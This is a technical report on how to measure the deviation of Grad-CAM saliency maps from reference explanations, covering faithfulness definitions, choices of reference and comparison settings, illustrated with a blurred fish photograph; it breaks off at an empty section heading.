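# Measuring how far a saliency map deviates from a reference explanation

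## What is compared, and what faithfulness means

A saliency map is a grid of numbers showing how much weight each part of an image had in a model's output. Software usually displays the grid as a heat-map, with red where the numbers are high. Researchers compute these maps mainly for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), image classifiers that pass small learned filters across a picture. A CNN returns a score for every class it has learned ("fish", "dog", "church") but no explanation of the scores, and researchers use saliency maps to try to explain part of where a score came from.

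Real photographs are often blurred, tinted or dark, and the saliency map for a poor photograph can look quite different from the map for a good one. Researchers measure the difference by scoring the poor photograph's map against a reference explanation, often the map for an undegraded copy of the same photograph. The score takes only a few lines of code to compute but is harder to interpret, partly because researchers use "faithfulness" to mean both the match between two maps and the match between a map and the model.

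### How Grad-CAM produces a map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method behind most of the maps discussed here. Grad-CAM produces class activation maps (CAMs), which are coarse saliency maps built from a late layer of the network, each for a single class. Earlier pixel-by-pixel methods produced finer maps, but for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" was nearly the same as the map for "dog".

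Grad-CAM needs a trained network, an image and a chosen class. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces an activation map, a small grid with high numbers where the image matches the filter's pattern. Grad-CAM uses the maps from the last convolutional layer because filters there tend to respond to meaningful things, such as parts of objects, and the maps still preserve position, which the later fully connected layers discard.

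The next step is to find out how much each filter matters for the chosen class, $c$. Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training, gives the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every activation map $A^k$: the rate at which the score would rise if the activation in that cell rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over all $Z$ cells of the map, which leaves one weight per filter:

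$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then adds up the activation maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets every negative total to zero (the function ReLU does this):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

A made-up case with two filters and a grid of four cells shows the arithmetic. Suppose that one filter responds to scales and has a weight of 0.5 for "fish", while the other responds to faces and has a weight of −0.4:

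$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}-0.4\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.0&-1.2\\0.6&0\end{pmatrix}\;\xrightarrow{\mathrm{ReLU}}\;\begin{pmatrix}2.0&0\\0.6&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The cell with the face scores below zero and drops out of the map. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative cells because they want only the features that raise the class score, and negative cells probably belong to other classes. Without this step their maps sometimes spread beyond the object and located it less well.

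A Grad-CAM map is coarse because it has only as many cells as the network's activation maps. For VGG, a standard classification network of the period, that means a 14 × 14 grid, so each cell covers a 16 × 16 block of pixels in a 224 × 224 input. Enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph smooths the blocks into blobs but adds no detail. The map can therefore show that the evidence for "tiger cat" lies on the cat without showing whether the stripes or the ears mattered.

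Averaging also gives each filter a single weight for the whole image, so the map cannot show that a pattern mattered in one corner but not in another. The original CAM method already used one weight per filter, but it took the weights directly from the network. It therefore required an architecture in which only one averaging step and one layer of weights separate the last activation maps from the class scores. In such a network, the Grad-CAM weights are the same as the CAM weights. They are fixed after training, so changing the image can change the map only through the activations. In networks with more layers between the last activation maps and the class scores, the gradients can change too.

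### Image bias and the Fish photograph

Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, studied how Grad-CAM maps change when the photograph deteriorates. They call the deterioration "bias", as engineers and physicists do when they mean a measurement error with a direction, caused by some circumstance of the recording. For example, a camera with the wrong white balance shifts every picture towards orange or every picture towards blue, whereas random noise has no such direction. Here, "image bias" means only a systematic degradation of the image, not prejudice against social groups, which is the most common sense of "bias" in discussions of AI fairness.

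Their experiments cover blur, colour shift and darkness, each with an adjustable level. For blur the level is σ, the standard deviation of the Gaussian filter that smears the image. For colour it is the distance from a neutral colour temperature of 6600 kelvin, the light of an overcast day. For darkness they blend a daytime and a night-time photograph of the same scene, pixel by pixel:

$$I_{\text{biased}} = (1-\rho)\,I_{\text{day}} + \rho\,I_{\text{night}}$$

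so that ρ = 0 is day and ρ = 1 is night. The zero point is partly a convention. A sharp photograph contains more information than a blurred copy of it, but a night scene is not a defective day scene. It counts as biased because the researchers took daylight as the normal condition, and their training images leaned towards daylight as well.

The running example is the paper's photograph of a man and a fish. An ordinary classifier, trained only on clean images, labels the sharp photograph "Fish", and its Grad-CAM map for that label highlights the fish. This is the clean map, which Zhang and colleagues call "Unbiased-CAM". The same classifier applied to a blurred copy gives the biased map, and as the blur increases, the highlighted region shifts from the fish to the man and the background. A debiased map comes from a different classifier, which Zhang and colleagues trained on degraded images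 to reproduce the clean maps. For this photograph, their debiased map at σ = 16 highlights the fish again.

Zhang and colleagues measure the size of the change with the Pearson correlation (PCC), which they print beside the maps. This similarity score is 1 when two maps rise and fall together exactly and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low.

| Blur level σ | Ordinary model's confidence in "Fish" | PCC of its map with the clean map |
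|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.988 | 0.814 |
| 16 | 0.390 | −0.314 |

The first row is true by construction, since at σ = 0 the map is its own reference. The map and the prediction both deteriorate between σ = 8 and σ = 16. At σ = 32 the classifier predicts "Dog". Grad-CAM can still produce a "Fish" map at that level, because it accepts any class the user names, but the map then shows the support for a label that the classifier would not have given. Anyone comparing maps across blur levels has to decide whether to keep the class fixed or use the predicted class at each level, because the two comparisons measure different things.

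### Three things a map can match

Reference agreement here means how similar a map is to its reference map on a stated measure, such as the PCC in the table. It can be computed from the two grids of numbers without access to the classifier.

Model faithfulness relates the map to the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper is about language models, but its definition also applies to images, as does its remark that a heat-map is a claim about which parts of the input were more relevant than others to the decision. A "Fish" map that highlights the man is unfaithful if his presence made no difference to the "Fish" score. If the classifier did use the man as evidence, the map is faithful and the fault is in the classifier.

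Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans. A map that highlights the fish is plausible because a person asked to find the fish would point to the same place.

An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate with a hypothetical system. A text classifier comes with heat-maps that highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and they make better decisions as a result. The system would do well in a user study, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For instance, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend might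 take the attached explanation for the model's actual grounds.

They conclude that human judgement has no place in evaluating faithfulness. People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, since if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Human labels are also unsuitable because they record what a model ought to rely on, while an explanation should be just as accurate when the model relies on the wrong thing. For the Fish photograph, a hand-drawn outline of the fish can therefore test a map's plausibility, but it cannot show whether a map that highlights the man describes the classifier accurately.

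Model faithfulness is also the hardest of the three to quantify. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it similarly, as accurate representation of the model's behaviour for a particular input, and shows that established measures of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One such measure, sufficiency, keeps only the part of the input that the explanation marks as important and records how much the model's score drops; a small drop is good. Another, comprehensiveness, deletes the marked part, so a large drop is good.

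Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier adds 0.6 to the "Fish" score if it detects the head or the tail, and 0.4 if it detects water, and an image contains all three. An explanation that marks only the head does better on sufficiency than one that marks only the water, because keeping only the head lowers the score by 0.4 and keeping only the water lowers it by 0.6. It does worse on comprehensiveness. Deleting the head leaves the score unchanged, because the tail is still there, while deleting the water lowers it by 0.4. Both results are valid, since sufficiency tests whether the marked part is enough for the prediction and comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction needs it. The general definition of faithfulness does not specify which to use. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful,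 and argue for measuring degrees of faithfulness rather than judging it yes or no.

Reference agreement differs from faithfulness and plausibility because it can serve as evidence for either. Selvaraju and colleagues used it for both. To test whether Grad-CAM was faithful, they covered patches of an image one at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and used the resulting occlusion map as their reference. Averaged over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with this reference was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, one of the pixel-level methods. These correlations are high enough to rank one method above the other, but too low to call either accurate. The comparison still bears on faithfulness to the network, because the reference came from the same network and image as the maps being tested. In a separate experiment, on a model that answers questions about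 pictures, they correlated Grad-CAM maps with maps of where people had looked to answer the same questions, and obtained 0.136. This result bears on plausibility because the reference came from people.

### Two uses of one word

Zhang and colleagues use the ordinary classifier's map of the clean image as their reference. They define a map's correctness as its similarity to this clean map, measure it by PCC, and call the result "CAM Faithfulness". This report calls it reference agreement. The biased map of the Fish photograph at σ = 16 scores −0.314, which is badly unfaithful by this measure.

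In the introduction to the same paper, Zhang and colleagues also write that a biased map represents what the CNN considers important in a biased image, and in the discussion they write that the baseline models' deviating maps "truly reflect the model reasoning". By that description, the map on the man is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. This is compatible with the paper's other use of faithfulness, which compares the map with another map rather than with the classifier, but it has less support. The paper reports agreement with the clean map at every blur level. It reports people's judgements under separate names, one of which, "CAM Truthfulness", includes a comparison with the cells that participants marked as important on a 5 × 5 grid. The statement about model reasoning rests on the fact that Grad-CAM uses the network's own activations and gradients, and not on any test like sufficiency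 or occlusion.

Such double use is common. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field's mathematical definitions and found papers that used one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. They distinguish faithfulness, which concerns the model's true decision process, from robustness, which concerns how much an explanation changes when the input changes. In their scheme, the fall in PCC across the blur levels of the Fish photograph is closer to a measurement of robustness, although they mainly consider tiny or invisible changes to the input, and blur at σ = 16 is a large, visible change.

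A change in the map can still be evidence about faithfulness when considered together with the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg describe, without endorsing it, an assumption behind many published tests: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under that assumption, an explanation should stay nearly the same when the input and output do. At σ = 8 the confidence in "Fish" had hardly changed, so any change in the map there is, if anything, evidence against its faithfulness. At σ = 16 the confidence had dropped to 0.390, so the classifier was doing something different and a faithful map should have changed.

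The score of −0.314 could therefore mean that blur made the map an inaccurate account of the classifier, or that blur changed what the classifier relied on and the map showed this change correctly. The debiased map is also ambiguous. A map that highlights the fish again may show that the retrained classifier now uses the fish, or only that it learned to produce the expected map. The correlation with the clean map does not distinguish between these cases.

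## Choosing the reference explanation

The score of −0.314 for the Fish photograph depends on the reference as much as on the map. Zhang and colleagues compared the blurred photograph's map with the clean map. Comparing it with an outline of the fish, or with a record of where people look in the photograph, would have given a different number with a different meaning. Researchers can choose among several kinds of reference, which differ in the effort they require and the errors they can reveal.

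### The clean map

Making a clean map takes little computation and no labeling. The researcher runs the ordinary classifier on the undegraded photograph and applies Grad-CAM, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Because this requires an undegraded copy, the clean map is mostly a reference for experiments in which researchers blur the photographs themselves. It can't be made when the only photograph available came from a badly focused camera.

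Zhukov, Benois-Pineau and Giot (2022), in *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI*, ran such an experiment on 50 photographs. They made 40 distorted versions of each photograph for each of four distortions (noise, blur, a brightness shift and a change of perspective), and compared the resulting maps with the same classifier's map for the original. They analysed the images that kept their predicted label separately from those that lost it, which was sensible because distortion can change the label, as when the Fish photograph becomes "Dog" at σ = 32. They argue that even a good explanation method's map should change when strong blur erases a contour that the network was using.

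High agreement with the clean map therefore shows only that the degradation barely changed the map. Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* that an explanation method that returns the same map for every image looks perfectly stable. The clean map may also be a poor account of the classifier.

### Human annotation

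People can create a reference explanation by outlining the object, clicking on the parts they find most useful for recognising it, or looking at the image while an eye tracker records their gaze. Outlines, usually called object masks, are the easiest to obtain because many image datasets already include them. Comparing a saliency map with any of these references measures the map's plausibility, because the annotators know nothing about the classifier.

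An object mask can miss what the classifier uses, even in ordinary photographs. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bird species that always appears in front of trees. The classifier may be using the trees to identify the species.

Gaze maps take more work to make. In the usual procedure, as Zhukov and colleagues describe it, researchers record where observers fixate, place a Gaussian bump about as wide as the area the eye sees sharply on each fixation, and add up the bumps from all observers. Eye trackers are slow to use on thousands of pictures, so the SALICON dataset uses mouse movements instead. Viewers saw each picture for five seconds and moved the cursor to bring parts of it into high resolution. Sixty people viewed each of the 10,000 photographs.

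The viewers could look wherever they liked and had no classification task. Zhukov and colleagues think the maps are still usable because attention soon settles on meaningful objects. They also argue that neural networks are biologically inspired and should therefore attend to the same things as people. This second argument is weak because a network can reach the same answer as a person from different evidence.

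Xu-Darme and colleagues used SALICON to score seven explanation methods on 50 photographs. Their classifier was ResNet50, a 50-layer CNN, fine-tuned on other images from the dataset. ML-FEM, which combines strong activations from many layers, had the highest average correlation with the gaze maps, at 0.57. SmoothGrad, which averages pixel-level gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.39, and Grad-CAM scored 0.28. A dummy explanation, a blob in the centre of every picture, scored 0.35 and beat five of the seven methods, presumably because the main object is usually near the centre and people look there.

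With 50 photographs and standard deviations of about 0.2, the gap between Grad-CAM and the blob could be chance, but a map that depends on neither the image nor the network should not come close to a real explanation. ML-FEM's result is also less impressive than it looks, because the method returns the same map for every class.

Xu-Darme and colleagues then compared the gaze scores with six measures of faithfulness to the model, which they call correctness. Methods with higher gaze correlation tended to rank lower on all six measures, strongly on two (rank correlations of −0.79 and −0.86) and weakly on the other four. Seven methods are too few to establish that gaze agreement and faithfulness generally conflict, but these results don't support using one as a substitute for the other.

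Researchers can also tune a model so that its saliency maps agree better with human ones. In *Enhancing Vision Transformer Explainability Using Artificial Astrocytes*, Echevarrieta-Catalan, Ribas-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) modified one layer of a vision transformer (an image classifier that uses attention layers instead of convolutions) to amplify some signals and damp others. They then searched for the settings that gave the most overlap with human maps from ClickMe, a dataset of regions that people clicked. On 2,982 photographs, Grad-CAM's average structural similarity (a score designed for judging image quality) to the human maps rose from 0.262 to 0.436. The rank correlation rose only from 0.370 to 0.378. The researchers write that the modified layer is for explanation only, not classification, so the higher-scoring maps come from a different computation than the one that makes the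 predictions.

Human annotation is more useful for auditing when it marks something the classifier should not use. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues studied social bias, rather than image bias, in classifiers that detect smiles in portraits. They selected the training images so that smiling was correlated with wearing a necktie, which in this dataset is closely linked to being male. They drew a rectangle around the usual position of the necktie and measured how much of each map's total saliency fell inside it.

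Several corrections to the classifier moved the map's weight out of the rectangle and towards the face. One correction changed only the score at which the classifier reports a smile, not the network itself, so the maps stayed the same, as expected. Sztukiewicz and colleagues also compared each corrected model's map with the original model's map, but their goal was a lower value inside the rectangle. A low share there is reassuring only if the explanation method would have marked the necktie had the classifier used it. To check that, researchers need a case where they already know what the classifier uses.

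### Ground truth by construction

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, built such cases from photographs of birds. Adding a watermark to every picture of one species would not have been enough, because a classifier could still learn to recognise the species by its plumage and ignore the watermark. Zhou and colleagues therefore scrambled the labels first. In a two-class problem, each picture keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the other label. A classifier that uses only the original picture then has an expected accuracy of at most

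$$p^* = \max(r,\,1-r)$$

At $r = 0.5$ this is the accuracy of a coin toss. Next, they add the watermark to the pictures that now have the positive label. Any classifier that does much better than $p^*$ must be using the watermark. It could in principle succeed by luck, but the probability of reaching accuracy $p$ on $N$ test pictures without the watermark is at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN\rfloor}^{N}\binom{N}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

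For 95% accuracy on 200 pictures at $r = 0.5$, this comes to about $10^{-44}$.

Besides watermarks, Zhou and colleagues used a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour and a stripe of noise. Blur, darkness and colour shift are also the image biases in the Fish example, but here they affect only part of the picture, and the classifier needs them as evidence.

They trained 100 networks, each on two similar species and one type of alteration, and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. A correct map for these networks should put nearly all its weight on the region where the alteration can occur. That region has to include places where a watermark is missing, because its absence is evidence for the negative class. None of the five explanation methods, which included Grad-CAM, met this standard consistently. The best was SHAP, which uses an idea from game theory to estimate each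 pixel's contribution. On average, it put 69% of its weight on regions that covered 40% of the picture. A random map would have put 40% of its weight there.

The details are also discouraging for anyone looking for hidden artefacts. The methods were often better at marking a watermark than at marking the place where one was missing. SHAP did better on large watermarks than on small ones, though people need the most help with small ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a "dry run" before analysing a real model, by training models that certainly use a known feature and checking that their explanation method marks it.

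Domeniconi and colleagues made synthetic pictures by pasting circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The reference explanation for each picture is the mask of the pasted shape. They drew the backgrounds for all six classes from the same collection so that the background could not reveal the class. Their four networks reached about 99% accuracy.

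They also used these masks to test metrics, comparing each metric's score with the map's similarity to the known mask across ten explanation methods. Scores from Average Drop, a common form of the sufficiency test, agreed least with that similarity. A map that marks the background in these pictures is certainly wrong, but a correct map may not need to cover the whole shape, since a network might recognise a square by its corners alone.

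In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) explain this difficulty by separating two meanings of "ground truth". It can mean the features that determine the correct label, or the features that influence the trained model's prediction. The mask of a shape is ground truth about the label, and Domeniconi and colleagues infer from the model's high accuracy that the mask also shows which features influence its prediction.

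FunnyBirds, a benchmark from 2023, measures the model's behaviour directly. Its pictures show artificial birds with separate parts, such as beaks and wings, and the software can draw any bird again without one of its parts. If $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the class score for the full picture, the importance of part $S_j$ is the drop in the score when that part is gone:

$$g_j = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}\setminus S_j)$$

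Cutting a beak out of a real photograph leaves a hole to fill, and the filling may affect the classifier. Drawing a new image without the beak avoids this problem. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the design to black-and-white images, tables and time series. They tested nine explanation methods and found significant limitations.

Removing one part at a time gives odd results when parts duplicate each other, as the head and tail do in the previous section's made-up classifier. Each gets an importance of zero, although together they account for 0.6 of the "Fish" score. Zhou and colleagues raise the same objection to tests that delete one feature after another.

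Researchers can know for certain which features a model uses if they write the model themselves. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for explanation methods, therefore pairs synthetic data with handcrafted models. It argues from the Rashomon effect, in which several models fit the same data equally well while using different features, so knowing the data is not enough to determine which features a given model uses. However, these synthetic setups are less realistic. *AttributionLab* (2023), another fully synthetic test environment, concedes that its settings "may appear primitive" beside real datasets and the networks trained on them.

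None of these constructions provides a reference for the Fish photograph. Zhou and colleagues knew what their classifiers used because they had controlled the labels, and FunnyBirds could redraw each picture with a part missing. Nobody has that control over an ordinary classifier and a new photograph. The correct map depends on what the classifier learned, which is what the map is supposed to show.

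A constructed test provides evidence about the explanation method that carries over to real classifiers fairly well when the method fails and less well when it succeeds. If a method misses a watermark that a classifier certainly uses, the absence of visible artefacts from its maps cannot show that a real classifier doesn't use them. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the results depended strongly on the type of alteration, so a method that finds watermarks may still miss a colour shift, and photographs contain much more varied evidence than either.

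### Maps from interpretable models

Some classifiers compute an explanation on the way to their prediction. ProtoPNet, for example, learns a set of prototypes, each of which matches a small patch from a training image. It compares every part of a new image with each prototype to produce a grid of similarities per prototype. It then reduces each grid to a single number and adds up the numbers with learned weights to get the class score. The grids show where the image resembled each prototype. Since the prediction depends on them, there is more reason to trust them as a description of the model than a map that another method computes afterwards.

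Amorim, Abreu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability*, used ProtoPNet's maps as ground truth for other methods. They trained models to detect cancer in a dataset of 327,680 small images of lymph node tissue, with one ordinary CNN and one ProtoPNet for each of three architectures. They ran eight saliency methods on the CNNs and compared the resulting maps with the ProtoPNets' maps on ten metrics. SmoothGrad and occlusion maps overlapped most with the reference. Deconvolution, an early method that traces activations back to the pixels, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one image, overlapped least. The results varied somewhat with the architecture.

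This ranking is hard to interpret because the maps and the references come from different networks. A CNN and a ProtoPNet may use different parts of the tissue even when both predict correctly (the Rashomon effect). LIME's low overlap could mean that LIME described the CNN badly, or that it correctly described a CNN that works differently from the ProtoPNet.

A better test would run the saliency methods on the ProtoPNet itself, so that both maps concerned the same model, though the result might not hold for other networks. The built-in map is also imprecise. Each cell in a late layer depends on a larger area of the image than the block it covers after enlargement, so the map can record the similarities exactly and still show only roughly which pixels produced them. Using this reference also requires training and tuning a second model, including the number and size of its prototypes.

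### A slow attribution as the standard for a fast one

The Shapley value, from game theory, is a well-known solution to the problem of the head and the tail. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the score when features are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. The Fish example has six orders. Water always adds 0.4. The head adds 0.6 when it comes before the tail and nothing when it comes after, so its average is 0.3, and the tail's is the same. The three values add up to 1.0, the full score.

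Exact Shapley values quickly become impossible to compute as the number of features grows. Three features have eight possible combinations, but the last convolutional layer of the VGG16 network has 512 activation maps and therefore $2^{512}$ combinations. In *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021), Jung and Oh wanted to weight these maps by their Shapley values instead of Grad-CAM's averaged gradients. They estimated the values from 10,000 random orderings of the maps and used the estimates as the reference for LIFT-CAM, their faster method, which needs only one backward pass.

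They first checked that the reference was repeatable by comparing the weights from separate runs using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights have the same proportions. With a single random order per run, the average similarity was 0.876 on ImageNet and only 0.384 on VOC. With 10,000 orders, it was above 0.999 on all three datasets they used. Anyone using an estimated reference should make the same check, because a noisy reference lowers the score of even a perfect method.

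LIFT-CAM's weights had a similarity to the standard of 0.980 on ImageNet, 0.918 on VOC and 0.924 on COCO, compared with 0.489, 0.404 and 0.441 for Grad-CAM's. LIFT-CAM's similarity on ImageNet fell to 0.879 when Jung and Oh used a convolutional layer two steps earlier, where more of the network lies between the activation maps and the class score.

These numbers show that LIFT-CAM approximates Shapley values well, but whether Shapley values describe the classifier well needs separate evidence. Jung and Oh offer some. On VOC, LIFT-CAM's Average Drop, where lower is better, was 17.15%, against 30.73% for Grad-CAM. On ImageNet the difference was small, 29.15% against 31.89%, even though LIFT-CAM's agreement with the standard was twice Grad-CAM's. Average Drop also did worst of the metrics in Domeniconi and colleagues' test. Finally, calculating Shapley values requires switching off activation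 maps in combinations that may never occur in normal use, and the network's response to them may be unrepresentative.

Some networks, such as ResNet50, don't need the approximation. If only a linear layer follows the activation maps, each map adds the same amount to the score regardless of which other maps are present, so the order in which they are added doesn't matter. Jung and Oh prove that LIFT-CAM then gives the exact Shapley weights, up to a constant factor that disappears when the saliency map is rescaled.

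A method named after Shapley values does not necessarily come close to the exact values. In a further experiment with 120 networks, Zhou and colleagues varied the share $r$ of pictures that kept their original labels and calculated how much of the credit Shapley values would give to the added alteration. For a nearly perfect classifier, this is at least $1.5 - r$, which means all of the credit at $r = 0.5$ and at least 70% at $r = 0.8$. SHAP followed the expected trend for watermarks but not for the other alterations.

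The occlusion maps that Selvaraju and colleagues used to test Grad-CAM belong here too, since they are slow to compute. Such a reference is generally worth computing when a researcher has already accepted the slow method and wants to know how much less accurate a faster one is.

### An average over retrained models

Training starts from random numbers, so two training runs on the same data produce different networks. A researcher can train the same architecture several times, compute a map for the same photograph from each network, and average the maps to reduce the influence of any single run. A close match between a network's map and this average suggests that the network relies on what networks of its type usually rely on. The method requires one full training run for each network in the average, but the researcher can reuse the networks for any number of photographs.

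The average can also describe no network at all. Suppose that half the networks use only the fish and the other half use only the man, and that each map has three cells, for the fish, the man and the background:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1,\,0,\,0)+\tfrac{1}{2}(0,\,1,\,0)=(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$$

A map that marks the fish and the man equally has a PCC of 1 with this average, although no network uses both. The correct map for any of the networks has a PCC of only 0.5. Because of the Rashomon effect, networks can split this way even when they are all equally accurate. The researcher should therefore compare the individual maps before averaging them. If the maps fall into groups, a separate average for each group is more informative. If they scatter without forming groups, their spread shows how much two maps can differ because of the random start alone.

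### Matching the reference to the purpose

For the Fish photograph, the clean map is the right reference for measuring how much blur changed the explanation, but not for finding out whether the classifier uses the man, because the clean map comes from a classifier whose workings are just as unknown.

| Purpose | Suitable reference | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Checking stability | The same model's clean map | How much the degradation changed the map |
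| Auditing a model | A marked region that the model should not use, after a dry run of the explanation method | Whether the map gives signs of reliance on that region |
| Helping a user | Masks, clicks or gaze maps from people who do the user's task | Whether the map marks what users consider important |
| Testing an explanation method | Ground truth by construction, or an interpretable model's own map if the method runs on that same model | Whether the method finds evidence that the model is known to use |
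| Testing a fast approximation | The slow attribution that it approximates, after a check that repeated runs agree | How much accuracy the faster method gives up |
| Finding what a type of model usually uses | An average over retrained models, if their maps do not fall into groups | Whether one model's map is typical |

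## Preparing two saliency maps for comparison

After choosing a reference, a researcher still has to decide which class to explain, which settings to use and how to process the values in the two maps. Any of these decisions can create a difference between the maps that the image degradation did not cause, or hide one that it did.

### The class and the question

At σ = 32, where the prediction has changed to "Dog", the score depends on which class each map explains. If both maps explain "Fish", the comparison shows how blur moved the support for "Fish". If each map explains its own image's predicted class, the comparison is between the evidence for "Fish" and the evidence for "Dog". Maps for these two classes could differ even on the sharp photograph, so a low score doesn't show how much of the difference came from blur. The predicted class is still the right choice for studying what users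 see, since they usually want an explanation of the answer they were shown.

Making maps for both classes on both images separates the effect of the class from the effect of the change to the image. *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (2021) does this for images altered to fool a classifier, mapping the correct class and the wrongly predicted class on both the original and the altered image. For the Fish photograph, comparing the sharp image's "Fish" and "Dog" maps would show the effect of the class alone, and comparing the "Fish" maps of the sharp and blurred images would show the effect of blur.

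*COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) expects a saliency map to change when the prediction changes and to stay the same otherwise. Consistency is the average similarity between the maps of an original image and a transformed version that keeps its label. Sensitivity is the average dissimilarity when the label changes. Sensitivity also covers changes in the model during training. The COSE score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a method that returns the same map for every image scores zero. Grad-CAM averaged 64.66%, the highest of seven methods.

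The requirement that the map change when the prediction changes is debatable. In one example, a transformation changes a correct prediction of "flamingo" to "ibis". The classifier could rely on the same part of the bird both times but detect different features there. A faithful map would then still highlight that part.

Two maps for the same class can also answer different questions. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?". "Why Husky?" asks for all the evidence for the label, including features that most dogs share. "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" asks only for evidence that favours one breed over the other. Ordinary Grad-CAM answers "Why Husky?". To answer the contrastive question, Elisha and colleagues take the gradient of the difference between two class scores:

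$$s = y^{\text{Husky}} - y^{\text{Shih-tzu}}$$

The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so the result is the husky map minus the shih-tzu map, both before the ReLU step. With made-up values for the dog's body, its eyes and the background:

$$(3,\,2,\,0)-(3,\,0,\,1)=(0,\,2,\,-1)$$

The body disappears from the contrastive map because it supports both breeds equally. Elisha and colleagues leave out the final ReLU because the negative cells are informative. Here, those cells are in the background, which favours "Shih-tzu". Both maps must be of the same type, because an ordinary map of the clean photograph would agree poorly with a contrastive map of the blurred one even if blur had changed nothing. They must also use the same alternative class. Elisha and colleagues choose the second-highest-scoring class from the same group, which could differ between the sharp and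 blurred images.

A researcher can also ask a partly contrastive question by accident, by computing the map from a class's probability instead of its score. Networks usually end with a softmax, which turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to one. "Fish" can therefore become more probable just because the score for "Dog" fell, so a map computed from the probability also reflects the evidence about other classes. With only two classes, this map's filter weights are proportional to those of the contrastive map. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, compute their maps from the score before the softmax.

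### Method, layer and settings

Many explanation methods have settings that change the map even when the image and classifier stay the same. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) measured this effect on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. For each one, they made a reference map, changed one setting, and compared the new map with the reference by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps.

| Method | What changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet50 |
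|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Random seed | 0.586 | 0.555 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Random seed | 0.741 | 0.722 |
| SmoothGrad | Number of noisy copies, from 50 to as many as 800 | 0.642 | 0.785 |
| Sliding patch | Patch width, between 5 and 53 pixels | 0.621 | 0.824 |
| Sliding patch | Patch width, by one pixel | 0.922 | 0.963 |

Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest area whose blurring destroys the prediction, and sliding a patch across the image produces an occlusion map. The LIME result matters most here because the random seed has nothing to do with the image or the model. If a LIME map of a blurred photograph had a structural similarity of 0.55 to the clean map, a change of seed could account for the whole difference. Researchers should use the same seed for both maps, then repeat the comparison with several other seeds.

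The same settings can also add more noise to one classifier's maps than to another's. Bansal and colleagues obtained much steadier SmoothGrad maps, with similarities of 0.965 and 0.978, from versions of the two networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to the image. A clean map and a debiased map come from differently trained networks, so the explanation method's settings could cause some of the difference between them. This is hard to detect from average accuracy scores over a dataset, because individual maps can change a lot while the average stays nearly the same.

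Using different explanation methods for the two maps can raise their similarity as well as lower it. The plain gradient maps of ResNet50 and its robust version had an average similarity of 0.239. When Bansal and colleagues replaced only the ordinary network's map with one from Guided Backpropagation, the similarity rose to 0.377, although the networks had not changed.

Grad-CAM has no random seed, but it requires a choice of layer. Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps for "tiger cat" located the animal progressively less well at shallower layers of VGG16. Even "the last convolutional layer" can be ambiguous. In the network that Arras and colleagues used, this layer consists of a convolution, a ReLU and a normalisation step, and they tried Grad-CAM on the output of each. They report the best-scoring variant of every method, which is reasonable for finding out how well a method can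 do, but a researcher without ground truth can't choose a variant that way.

### Position

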